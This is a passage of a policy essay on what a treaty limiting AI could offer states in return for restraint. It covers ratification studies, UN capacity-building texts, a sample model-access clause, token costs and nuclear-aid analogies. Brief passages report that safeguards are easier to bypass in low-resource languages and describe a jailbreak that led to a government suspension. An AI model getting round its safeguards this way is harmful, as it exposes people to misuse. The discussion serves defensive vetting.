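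In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied participation directly by counting ratifications of 211 global environmental treaties, allowing for how long each had been open. Treaties that offered assistance to all members had 79% more ratifications, other things being equal. Treaties that offered assistance specifically to developing countries had 648% more, or about seven and a half times as many. Specific obligations reduced ratifications by 30%, while enforcement provisions made no significant difference.

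The 648% figure is hard to attribute entirely to aid, because drafters who hope for worldwide membership are presumably more likely to offer aid to developing countries. The study also recorded only whether a treaty provided assistance, not how much, so drafters cannot use it to decide how large an inducement should be. The result on enforcement is also limited, since many of the enforcement provisions may be little more than nominal, as Bernauer and colleagues admit, whereas a ban on selling chips would not be. Still, the evidence favours an inducement for developing countries, especially because treaties on global public goods attracted 45% fewer ratifications, and protection from dangerous AI is a global public good.

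### What could move the United States or China

*International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that an effective treaty would need both the United States and China. Inducements that suit other states offer these two little, because both already have strong models. Sharing AI abroad might increase their companies' market share, but they can pursue that without a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

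Other countries could threaten trade restrictions against states that stay out of the treaty. Before the Paris Agreement, Shepherd (2014) argued in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* that provisions on trade with non-parties could broaden American participation in a climate treaty. He cited precedents in the Montreal Protocol and the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste. But with AI, the two countries that others would need to pressure are also the main suppliers of the models they want. A large group of importers could make staying out less attractive, but it would have to give up a lot to do so.

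China wants access to advanced American chips. But chips valuable enough to compensate China for restraint would also strengthen it against the United States. The United States would therefore want proof of how China used them, and China would want assurance that the supply would not stop once it had given up its own programme. A promise of future benefits is worth even less if one side might gain a large enough lead to break it without consequences.

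Security is a more plausible reason for either country to sign. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that an AI catastrophe would cost the frontier state in the worked example $20 trillion. Its security gain of $100 billion a year then corresponds to its government expecting that joining would reduce the annual chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the government instead expected a reduction of 1.1 points, the gain would be $220 billion and the state would join in both cases. The entire $5 billion benefit package is worth as much as a reduction of one-fortieth of a percentage point.

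Governments do not calculate this neatly, and a benefit could still help a leader defend the agreement at home. But when the stakes are anywhere near this large, a frontier state's decision depends mainly on how dangerous it thinks unrestrained development is and whether it can verify that its rival has stopped. A clause on chips might settle a close decision for China, but it is hard to think of a benefit other countries could offer the United States that would matter as much as China's restraint.

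## What developing countries ask for at the United Nations

States with no frontier AI developers, for which the size of the inducement matters most, have asked at the United Nations for computing power, models, data, skills, money, technology transfer and a voice in decisions. They base these requests on development and fairness, and do not offer restraint in return.

### The 2024 resolution on capacity building

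The broadest list of requests is in a resolution that China drafted and the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers only non-military AI. Its fifth paragraph encourages states, especially developed ones, to offer technical assistance, training, research cooperation, capacity-building centres and "voluntary joint international research laboratories". UN member states have therefore already agreed to encourage a kind of joint laboratory, but as a form of aid, with no limit on what anyone develops elsewhere.

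The resolution does not oblige any state to do this, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. Eleven of its fifteen numbered paragraphs begin with "encourages" or "calls upon". Under the resolution, technology should be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", so its owner can refuse or charge the full price. Only the Secretary-General was given a task with a date, to report on developing countries' difficulties at the Assembly's eightieth session, within existing resources. On the seven questions applied to the draft treaties, the resolution's fifth paragraph would score about 3 out of 14, with one point each for its suppliers, its list of goods and its recipients.

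Two passages would be awkward for a treaty that limits AI. The first, in the preamble, says that states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. MIRI's draft caps new training equally for everyone, but larger existing models stay in use, so the states whose developers made them would keep a lead that no other state could lawfully close. The obvious thing for a drafter to offer in exchange is access to those models.

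The sixth paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It was presumably written with American restrictions in mind, since China's ambassador used the occasion to criticise a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI. But developing countries would probably also quote it against a treaty that denies chips to non-parties. Drafters could respond by exempting non-parties that follow the rules, as the Montreal Protocol does.

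### What the requests amount to

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. It led to a Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss AI governance. The Compact's AI section, which appears in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, includes a view on who should pay. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the topics proposed for the Dialogue.

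| Request | 2024 resolution | Compact and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Wider access to "infrastructure"; no mention of computing power | Capacity in high-performance computing |
| Models | Weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI | Access to AI applications; open models |
| Data | More languages in training data | Open data |
| Skills | Training, workshops, capacity-building centres | Skills related to high-performance computing |
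| Money | More financing, partly through voluntary initiatives | More investment, particularly from business and philanthropy |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | Use of existing UN mechanisms to narrow the gap |
| Voice | Meaningful participation in AI governance | A forum open to every government |

The texts are most specific about training people, which costs suppliers little and doesn't require them to share models. They are vaguest about computing power and models, which a treaty would ration. The Compact seeks funding first from companies and foundations, and asks the Secretary-General only for voluntary funding options, which he has since submitted.

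The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) puts the complaint more strongly. The Group of 77 is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, and its foreign ministers met with China's on 25 September 2026. They said that the "inequitable structures and outcomes" of the trading, financial, monetary and technological systems persist, reaffirmed the right to development, and asked that UN reform give developing countries more voice and representation. Ministers who think technology is unjustly distributed are unlikely to regard a share of it as a favour, or to think they should give something up in return.

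### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two civil society coalitions called for AI development led by the Global South and grounded in human rights.

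The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, but no negotiated commitments. Governments had settled for this when they set up the Dialogue. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, one draft of the Dialogue's terms of reference mentioned a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the next provided for talks on a declaration. Under the final version, the results can only inform a later review of the Compact and further discussions.

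AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier (de Mooij, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, Center on International Cooperation, 2026). But at the Security Council that same month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also registered a "strong objection" to the Scientific Panel as constituted. Developing countries are thus making their requests at the United Nations while the United States, one of the two main suppliers, rejects its authority over AI.

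### The vote of November 2026

In late November 2026 Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every member state, to back the Panel and the Dialogue after their first year. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and other Russian outlets give 42 abstentions. The UN's figure is probably right because it brings the total to 183, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms.

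Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, which has thirteen paragraphs and leaves out military uses, Kommersant reported. It affirms a central coordinating role for the UN. It also stresses capacity building, technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, and "digital sovereignty", according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Most of this was already in the 2024 resolution, but digital sovereignty was not. It matters for a treaty because a government that wants control over its own technology will be wary of a hosted model that a foreign company can switch off.

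The opponents objected mainly to Russia's process. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. The United States also objected to the substance, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies. This probably referred to open-source AI, which critics said earlier versions had overemphasised. Russia removed some of the disputed passages, but Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

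Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a less flattering explanation, saying that Western resistance had been clearest in the discussions of technology sharing and development aid. Both accounts may be partly true. But two years earlier, under a different administration, the United States had supported a text that included technology transfer, so the vote is poor evidence of what Western governments would agree to share under a treaty.

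The vote is better evidence that developing countries do not act as a single bloc. The Group of 77 says it represents two-thirds of the world's nations, or about 129 of the UN's 193 members. Even if all 79 votes in favour had come from the group, about 50 of its members would not have voted in favour. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making the technology and its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. A treaty could meet this small, practical complaint by paying for delegations as well as giving them votes.

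The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026. The draft will probably pass because the same states sit in both bodies, but approval would not make its requests binding.

### Why access alone is not enough

The Scientific Panel's brief on capacity building, published in November 2026, is more directly relevant to what a treaty should offer. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel finds that access to AI alone does not ensure that a country benefits. AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can bypass their safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. How much a country benefits also depends on local expertise, relevant data and working institutions, which counts of chips, models or trainees do not measure.

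Given the finding on safety protections, a treaty body that tests a model only in English could clear it for a country where its safeguards fail in the language most people speak. Vetting would have to cover recipients' languages, using test questions written with native speakers. The panel recommends such questions as a way for countries to check performance themselves. This testing is cheap compared with computing power, and it gives the recipient skills that a supplier can't withdraw.

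The panel also finds that countries need not develop frontier models to benefit, and that AI tools built for specific tasks have already brought documented gains in health and agriculture. A treaty with a compute threshold is unlikely to restrict such tools, since a crop-disease model would probably use far less compute than the threshold. But the finding could weaken the treaty's bargaining power. If much of what a poor country needs is a modest model, local data and trained staff, it can seek them from aid donors, or from China, without accepting any limit.

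### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built the World AI Cooperation Organization around that kind of help. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to both Xinhua and Reuters. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, so at least 37 countries have signed.

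The agreement sets out the organization's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. According to Xinhua, its first priority is capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The organization would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role and the Global Digital Compact. Members remain free to work with anyone else.

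Its sponsors have not announced any restraints it would ask of members. Xinhua says membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. Members could later decide that some constraint is necessary, but nothing suggests they plan to. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in the AI race.

The organization had not begun work in July, and China's announcements named no budget or quantity of computing power or training places, so it is unknown how much the organization will deliver. If China joined a treaty that limits AI, the parties could use the organization to deliver benefits, and poorer members would not have to learn the procedures of another agency.

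### Benefits as a right and benefits as payment

These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether people are entitled to a share in AI or whether states receive benefits in exchange for accepting limits. A state that refuses the limits would lose its claim to benefits only under the second view.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the fullest recent argument for an entitlement. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. Leaving people free to buy a product they cannot afford does not meet this standard. They give two inventions as examples. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died in births that forceps might have made safe. Volvo let other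 carmakers use its three-point seat belt from 1959 without paying royalties, and the design spread around the world.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider five arguments for sharing the benefits of technology. The first is based on human rights, since under the Universal Declaration of 1948 everyone has the right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". The second is based on beneficence, because technology could prevent a great deal of suffering and wasted potential. The third is that nobody chooses where they are born, so birthplace is a poor reason for some people to benefit and others to go without. The fourth is that inventors draw on knowledge built up by people all over the world, and the fifth is that the rules of the global economy have helped to cause the inequality that already exists when new technologies arrive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think any one of these arguments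 settles the matter, but they find the five together sufficient in most cases.

They acknowledge weaknesses in the human-rights argument. It may cover only technologies that people require to meet basic needs, and most uses of AI are not yet necessary for that. It leaves unclear whether states or developers owe the benefit, and it stops supporting benefit-sharing once basic needs are met. Their claim concerns material benefit rather than any right to a say in governance, so developing countries' demand for that say needs a separate defence.

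The objection from treaty design is that a benefit every state receives gives no state a reason to join. A benefit that a state gets whether or not it signs adds the same amount to V and O, so it cancels out of the condition for joining, V − C > O. In the worked example, the state with no developers gained 4 by joining when the parties excluded outsiders. If the parties gave every state, members or not, 5 of the 6 they had offered this state as an inducement, this state's outside option (O) would rise from 1 to 6 and it would lose 1 by joining.

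The arithmetic is correct, but people may still have the entitlement. One package of benefits can't both honour it in full and give governments a full incentive for restraint. There is also a moral objection to making all the benefits conditional on signing. Governments decide whether to sign, while the people who would go without a diagnostic tool are mostly patients who had no part in the decision.

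A drafter can reduce the conflict by dividing the benefits into two groups. Every country could get tools for basic needs, such as crop advice, medical screening and storm warnings, along with help to test them in local languages. Only parties to the treaty could get newer vetted models, computing time and places in a joint laboratory. If the unconditional part were worth 1 instead of 5, the state in the example would still gain 3 by joining. This division fits the human-rights argument fairly well, since that argument is strongest for basic needs. It would not satisfy someone who thinks humanity's shared contribution to knowledge entitles everyone to the best models.

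A country can be entitled to benefits and still have to meet some conditions, just as a patient with a right to a medicine may still need a prescription because the rule protects people from harm. A treaty could likewise require recipients to secure a model against theft and forbid its use in attacks without denying anyone's claim to benefit. Requiring recipients to give up training their own models is harder to justify as protection, unless that training would endanger others. For a poor country that could not come close to the threshold for years, the condition looks much more like something demanded in exchange for the benefits.

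## Writing a clause on access to vetted AI models

Access to newer vetted models is the benefit a treaty can most plausibly reserve for its parties, since outsiders can already download older ones. The published drafts cover the subject in one line at most. A full clause has to specify which models it covers, who approves them, in what form parties receive them, how much each party can use them, at what price, and how soon.

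### Which models the clause covers

A clause that lists models by name would be out of date within months. A safer clause would promise access to the most capable model that each provider sells to the public in its home country. The entitlement then improves with every release, and nobody has to amend an annex.

In 2026, however, this wording would have left out the strongest versions. That June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went to vetted cyber-defence users, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*. OpenAI gave unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general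 use* (2026). Anthropic kept its two-form arrangement for the September versions, giving Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Even in the public version, safeguards send many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version. A hospital laboratory asking about a dangerous pathogen might therefore get an answer from a weaker model. Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards.

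Promising every party the unrestricted version would be hard to defend, because the safeguards exist to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons. But a treaty could let a recipient's hospitals and security teams apply for that version under the same published criteria as institutions in the provider's country.

### Who vets the models, and against what

The developer knows the model best but wants to sell it. The provider's government has expert testers but also its own security interests. A treaty body would be more neutral, but at first it would probably have to borrow testers from national institutes.

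Passing a safety test may not secure access to a model, as events in June 2026 showed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company worked with the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. Three days after the release, Washington barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The government did not detail its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, but considered the flaws exposed by the jailbreak minor.

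Two weeks later the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions, without publicly explaining how it had chosen them. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 was still restricted at that point. Anthropic later restored it.

A foreign ministry with a treaty right to "vetted models" would have lost its service that evening and had no place in the queue to get it back. The clause therefore has to bind the provider's government as well as the provider. That government could keep the right to object on security grounds, but it should have to give the treaty body its reasons by a fixed date.

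Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so no model would pass a vetting standard that required perfect resistance. The standard could instead specify how much effort to jailbreak it a model must withstand. For example, a model might pass if a team of agreed size finds no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly, in an agreed number of hours. The team would have to work in the recipients' main languages as well as in English. A second set of tests should check whether the model performs well on the tasks recipients want it for.

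### The form of access

Dennis and colleagues distinguish access through finished applications, programming interfaces and openly released models. A treaty has two further options between programming interfaces and open release. It could let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, or it could put the model's weights on machines that the provider or a treaty body supervises.

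| Form | What the recipient can do | What the provider can see or stop | What the recipient depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, such as a chat website | Ask questions and upload documents | Every conversation; can block a user or topic | The provider's design and prices; an internet connection |
| Hosted access through a programming interface | Build its own services, such as a triage tool for clinics | Every request; can refuse it or close the account | The provider's prices and goodwill; a connection; local programmers |
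| Hosted access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model to local languages, laws and forms | Every request and all the training examples | The provider, which keeps the adapted model; local data and programmers |
| Weights on supervised machines | Run the model at home and keep running it if the connection fails | Tampering and total use; content only if the recipient agrees | Chips, electricity, repairs and new versions from abroad |

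Hosted access with fine-tuning seems the best default for most parties. It lets a country build services in its own language while the provider keeps the weights. Drafters should specify whether fine-tuning counts towards the treaty's compute threshold, since it is a kind of training.

Monitoring will cause friction, especially with governments that want digital sovereignty. By default, Anthropic keeps data from use of its Fable models for 30 days to check for misuse. A health ministry may be unwilling, or legally unable, to leave patients' records with a foreign company for that long. Anthropic is preparing an alternative for business customers, in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure. A treaty could require providers to offer the same to governments.

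Supervised machines give the recipient the most independence, because an export order issued abroad would not immediately stop a model already running in the country. They are also the most expensive form of access and the most exposed to theft, so they make most sense as a backup for essential services.

### Promising a stock: the nuclear fuel bank

Two existing supply arrangements specify a quantity. The IAEA owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, suitable for power reactors but not for bombs. The IAEA describes the bank as a last resort for member states that cannot get fuel any other way. To use it, a state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and no safeguards issue pending before the agency's board. The state must also pay for the fuel, so the bank protects against supply interruptions but does not make nuclear power more affordable.

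This kind of insurance is cheap. NucNet puts the donations for the fuel bank at $150 million, enough for an estimated 20 years, or $7.5 million a year. The donors include the United States, the European Union, Kazakhstan and a private foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no state had requested any of the fuel by the time it was published. Insurance can be worthwhile even if it is never used, but the lack of requests means that nobody has tested whether the fuel would arrive promptly in a political crisis.

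*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares the IAEA's uranium fuel bank with its proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would spread access to advanced AI. A closer AI equivalent would be a treaty body that holds a vetted model's weights and has enough computers to run it for parties whose normal access has stopped. Uranium keeps well, and the IAEA mainly has to recertify its sixty cylinders for transport, whereas providers would have to keep replacing a stored model with newer ones.

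Britain has led a proposal for a cheaper kind of nuclear assurance, a promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. For AI, a government could promise to issue export licences in advance and leave them in force except on grounds listed in the treaty. This would address what happened in June 2026 more directly than a reserve would, although a reserve would still help if the government broke its promise.

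### Promising a share: the Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under Article 12 of the WHO (2025) text, each "participating manufacturer" would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. A factory making 50 million doses a month would donate at least 5 million and reserve up to 5 million more for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

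Unlike a fixed quantity, a percentage gives the WHO more doses as production rises, so nobody has to forecast demand. The WHO also receives doses as they are made, rather than after rich buyers have had theirs.

But the promise isn't yet in force. The agreement leaves most of its terms, including the definition of a participating manufacturer, to an annex, and no state can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted that annex. The Assembly extended the talks in May 2026, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have produced no agreement, although negotiators reported considerable progress in November (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments have reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement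 PABS Annex*, 2026).

One dispute is over how to hold companies to the promise. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke in September wanted standard binding contracts with manufacturers. The European Union opposes them, and its chief negotiator criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

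Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid part of this delay by defining in the main text which companies owe the benefit. They would still need the right countries to join. The United States will not be bound by the Pandemic Agreement, as BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* notes, and an AI supply clause would be much less valuable without American providers.

For AI, the equivalent of a production share would be a percentage of the computing capacity a provider uses to serve customers. Providers treat their total capacity as a trade secret, so recipients would struggle to check whether they were getting their share. A fixed allowance is easier to verify. Drafters could add a rule that, in a shortage, the provider may not cut recipients' use by a larger percentage than it cuts other customers' use.

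### What an allowance would cost

Suppose a clause gives each party enough hosted use for 50,000 public employees, such as nurses, teachers and tax officials. Each sends 20 requests a day on 250 days a year, which makes 250 million requests. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose also that an average request contains 2,000 tokens, including any attached document, and that the answer contains 500. At Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2, the yearly cost per party is:

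| | Tokens a year | Price per million tokens | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (input) | 500 billion | $8 | $4 million |
| Answers (output) | 125 billion | $40 | $5 million |
| Total | 625 billion | | $9 million |

This comes to $180 per employee, and $900 million for 100 parties. Reusing text would lower the cost. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are always the same treatment manual, the provider can cache them and charge $0.20 per million to reread them. The total then falls to about $6.1 million, excluding the charge for storing the manual.

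Other assumptions would raise the cost. Models tend to split text in under-represented languages into more tokens than the same text in English, and a language that needed twice as many would double the bill to $18 million. Software agents, which work through long tasks on their own, also use far more tokens than people asking questions. An engineer whose agents read 10 million cached tokens and 1 million new ones and write 200,000 each day would spend $18 a day. A thousand such engineers would cost $4.5 million a year, half as much as all 50,000 employees in the example. A promise of "access for 50,000 users" is therefore too vague to budget for.

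Drafters can express the allowance in tokens or in dollars of credit. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, so the same use would have cost $11.25 million before the latest price cut. Such a cut benefits the provider if the allowance is in tokens, and the recipient if it is in dollars. Dollar credit also lets the recipient choose a cheaper model, which is often sensible, and Anthropic recommends starting with its Opus 5.5 model for most everyday work. Credit seems better for recipients, as long as the treaty also guarantees a minimum number of tokens in case prices rise.

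An equal allowance for every party would be generous to Tuvalu and worth less than one cent per person in India. A basic amount for each party plus an amount per inhabitant would be fairer, though India's share would then be a large part of the total cost.

### Price and speed

Serving an extra customer on spare machines costs a provider less than the list price, so donating access costs it less than donating cash of the same face value. Drafters could borrow the Pandemic Agreement's split and make half the allowance free and half available at a capped price. A small payment would discourage waste, but the poorest parties would probably need an exemption.

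Delay can remove much of a model's value. A party that received each model six months after release would get Fable 5 only in December 2026, when Anthropic was already selling two newer versions. The differences between versions can be large. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, while Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%. A 60-day deadline would leave some time for vetting and for tests in other languages without making the model obsolete by the time it arrives.

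### What recipients need besides the model

A model that arrives on time may still go unused where people lack electricity, an internet connection or training, or where it works badly in their language. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) sets out prerequisites for readiness in recipient countries as well as sharing mechanisms.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose 60% of the 50,000 employees have reliable electricity and an internet connection, half of those have learned to use the model, and it works well enough in their language for 70% of their tasks. Only 21% of the planned use would take place, so the $9 million allowance would provide about $1.9 million of useful service. Doubling the allowance would not increase that amount, but training the other half of the connected employees would double it.

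What a country needs depends on the form of access. Hosted access stops working when the internet connection fails. Supervised machines avoid that problem, but a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, which is hard to guarantee where the grid fails every afternoon. A clause could let recipients exchange part of their allowance for connections, backup power or training. Providers may resist because they would have to pay for these in cash, so the exchange rate could be well below one dollar per dollar of credit.

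### Binding companies when only states sign

A treaty binds governments, which must then make their companies supply the models. The most forceful method is to make supply a condition of something the company needs. In the pandemic talks, the African countries want manufacturers to sign benefit contracts with the WHO before receiving data on pathogens. Under an AI treaty, governments could refuse permission to train a model or operate a large cluster of chips until the developer had signed a supply contract. Under a near-total ban on new training, such as the one MIRI proposes, the condition should apply to operating chips, because a developer that only sells its existing models would never need a training permit.

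Governments can also buy access and give it to poorer countries. This requires no coercion, but it leaves recipients dependent on the donor's budget each year. As large customers, governments could also write terms for poorer countries into their own contracts. Article 14 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement only requires parties to "consider" such terms in their purchases. But Article 9 requires each party to have a policy on including access terms in contracts for research it funds. Those terms may cover affordable pricing and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. A similar rule would have less effect on frontier AI developers, which rely mainly on private money.

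A levy spreads the cost across the industry. A 1% levy would need $90 billion of annual sales to cover the $900 million in the example. But the money raised cannot buy a model that the company declines to sell or the government declines to license. A levy therefore works best together with a duty to supply, so that it pays providers for what the licence obliges them to deliver.

### A sample clause

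The following clause combines these choices. Its figures are illustrative, and "Article X" stands for the treaty's rules on suspending benefits. Annexes would list the supplier and recipient parties.

1. Each supplier party shall require every provider in its jurisdiction with AI sales above $1 billion a year to offer recipient parties hosted access, including fine-tuning, to the most capable vetted model that the provider sells to the public at home.
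2. The provider shall begin supply within 60 days of the model's public release. The treaty body shall complete its vetting within 45 days of release, and a supplier party that objects on security grounds shall give the treaty body written reasons within the same period.
3. Each recipient party may use $9 million of access a year, valued at list prices, from providers of its choice. Half shall be free, and the price of the other half shall not exceed 50% of the list price.
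4. Each supplier party shall issue the necessary export licences in advance and may suspend them only under Article X.
5. If supply stops for more than seven days for reasons not covered by Article X, the treaty body shall supply the recipient from its reserve at the supplier party's expense.

A recipient that used its full allowance would pay at most $2.25 million for $9 million of access. The clause would score about 13 out of 14 on the seven questions applied to the draft treaties, losing a point because its conditions depend on Article X, which is still unwritten. The United States would probably object most to the fourth paragraph, which would require it to justify an order like that of June 2026 to a treaty body.

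## Checking whether shared benefits spread dangerous capability

A clause that reliably gives treaty members access to AI will also give it to governments that later cheat or leave the treaty. Critics of benefit-sharing argue that aid for peaceful use builds the skills and tools needed for dangerous use, whatever the recipient intended when it signed. A government that signed honestly can change its mind after a coup or a border war, when it already has the necessary engineers and machines.

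Dennis and colleagues list added risk as one of five main challenges for benefit-sharing, because sharing could give more people access to systems with dangerous capabilities. Adan and colleagues include the concern in their definition, which covers fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The third pillar can conflict with the second, and nuclear history offers some evidence of how serious that conflict can be.

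### Whether civilian nuclear aid spread the bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, makes the strongest case that civilian nuclear assistance helped spread nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state promised another civilian nuclear help. In statistical tests, states that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

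In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar result for the IAEA's own technical cooperation. They found a higher risk of proliferation among states that received the agency's help with the fuel cycle (making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use). This is awkward for drafters of an AI treaty, because the IAEA's projects are the obvious model for capacity building.

Neither result proves that the aid caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants the option of building a bomb has a reason to seek civilian nuclear aid, so existing interest in weapons may explain some of the association.

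Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the wider belief that nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that it also creates political obstacles, because foreign intelligence services watch power reactors closely and a country that runs them on imported fuel has a lot to lose from sanctions. Miller tested the argument on yearly records for each country from 1954 to 2000, along with American intelligence assessments and sanctions. In the table, an energy programme means a power reactor in operation or under construction, except in the first row, which counts only operating reactors.

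| | With energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, operating reactors only | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, including reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
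| Years of seeking weapons in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first two rows point in opposite directions, and both depend on very few events. The 0.51% figure represents about four new weapons programmes, and the 0.17% figure represents one. After Miller controlled for wealth and industry, countries with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power, so they rule out a very large effect more convincingly than a moderate one.

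The evidence on detection is stronger, though it comes from only 60 declassified assessments of 15 countries. American analysts were much less likely to miss a weapons programme in a country with power reactors, but they were hardly more accurate overall because they often overestimated progress.

Taiwan shows how dependence on a supplier can give that supplier leverage. At a 1977 meeting on American pressure over its nuclear programme, most Taiwanese officials said they had to give in. Nuclear plants would soon provide half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, but by 1963 its officials had found that reactors using American enriched uranium made more financial sense. Those reactors came with American inspections. Miller warns that these are easy cases for the theory,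 since both governments were on friendly terms with the United States.

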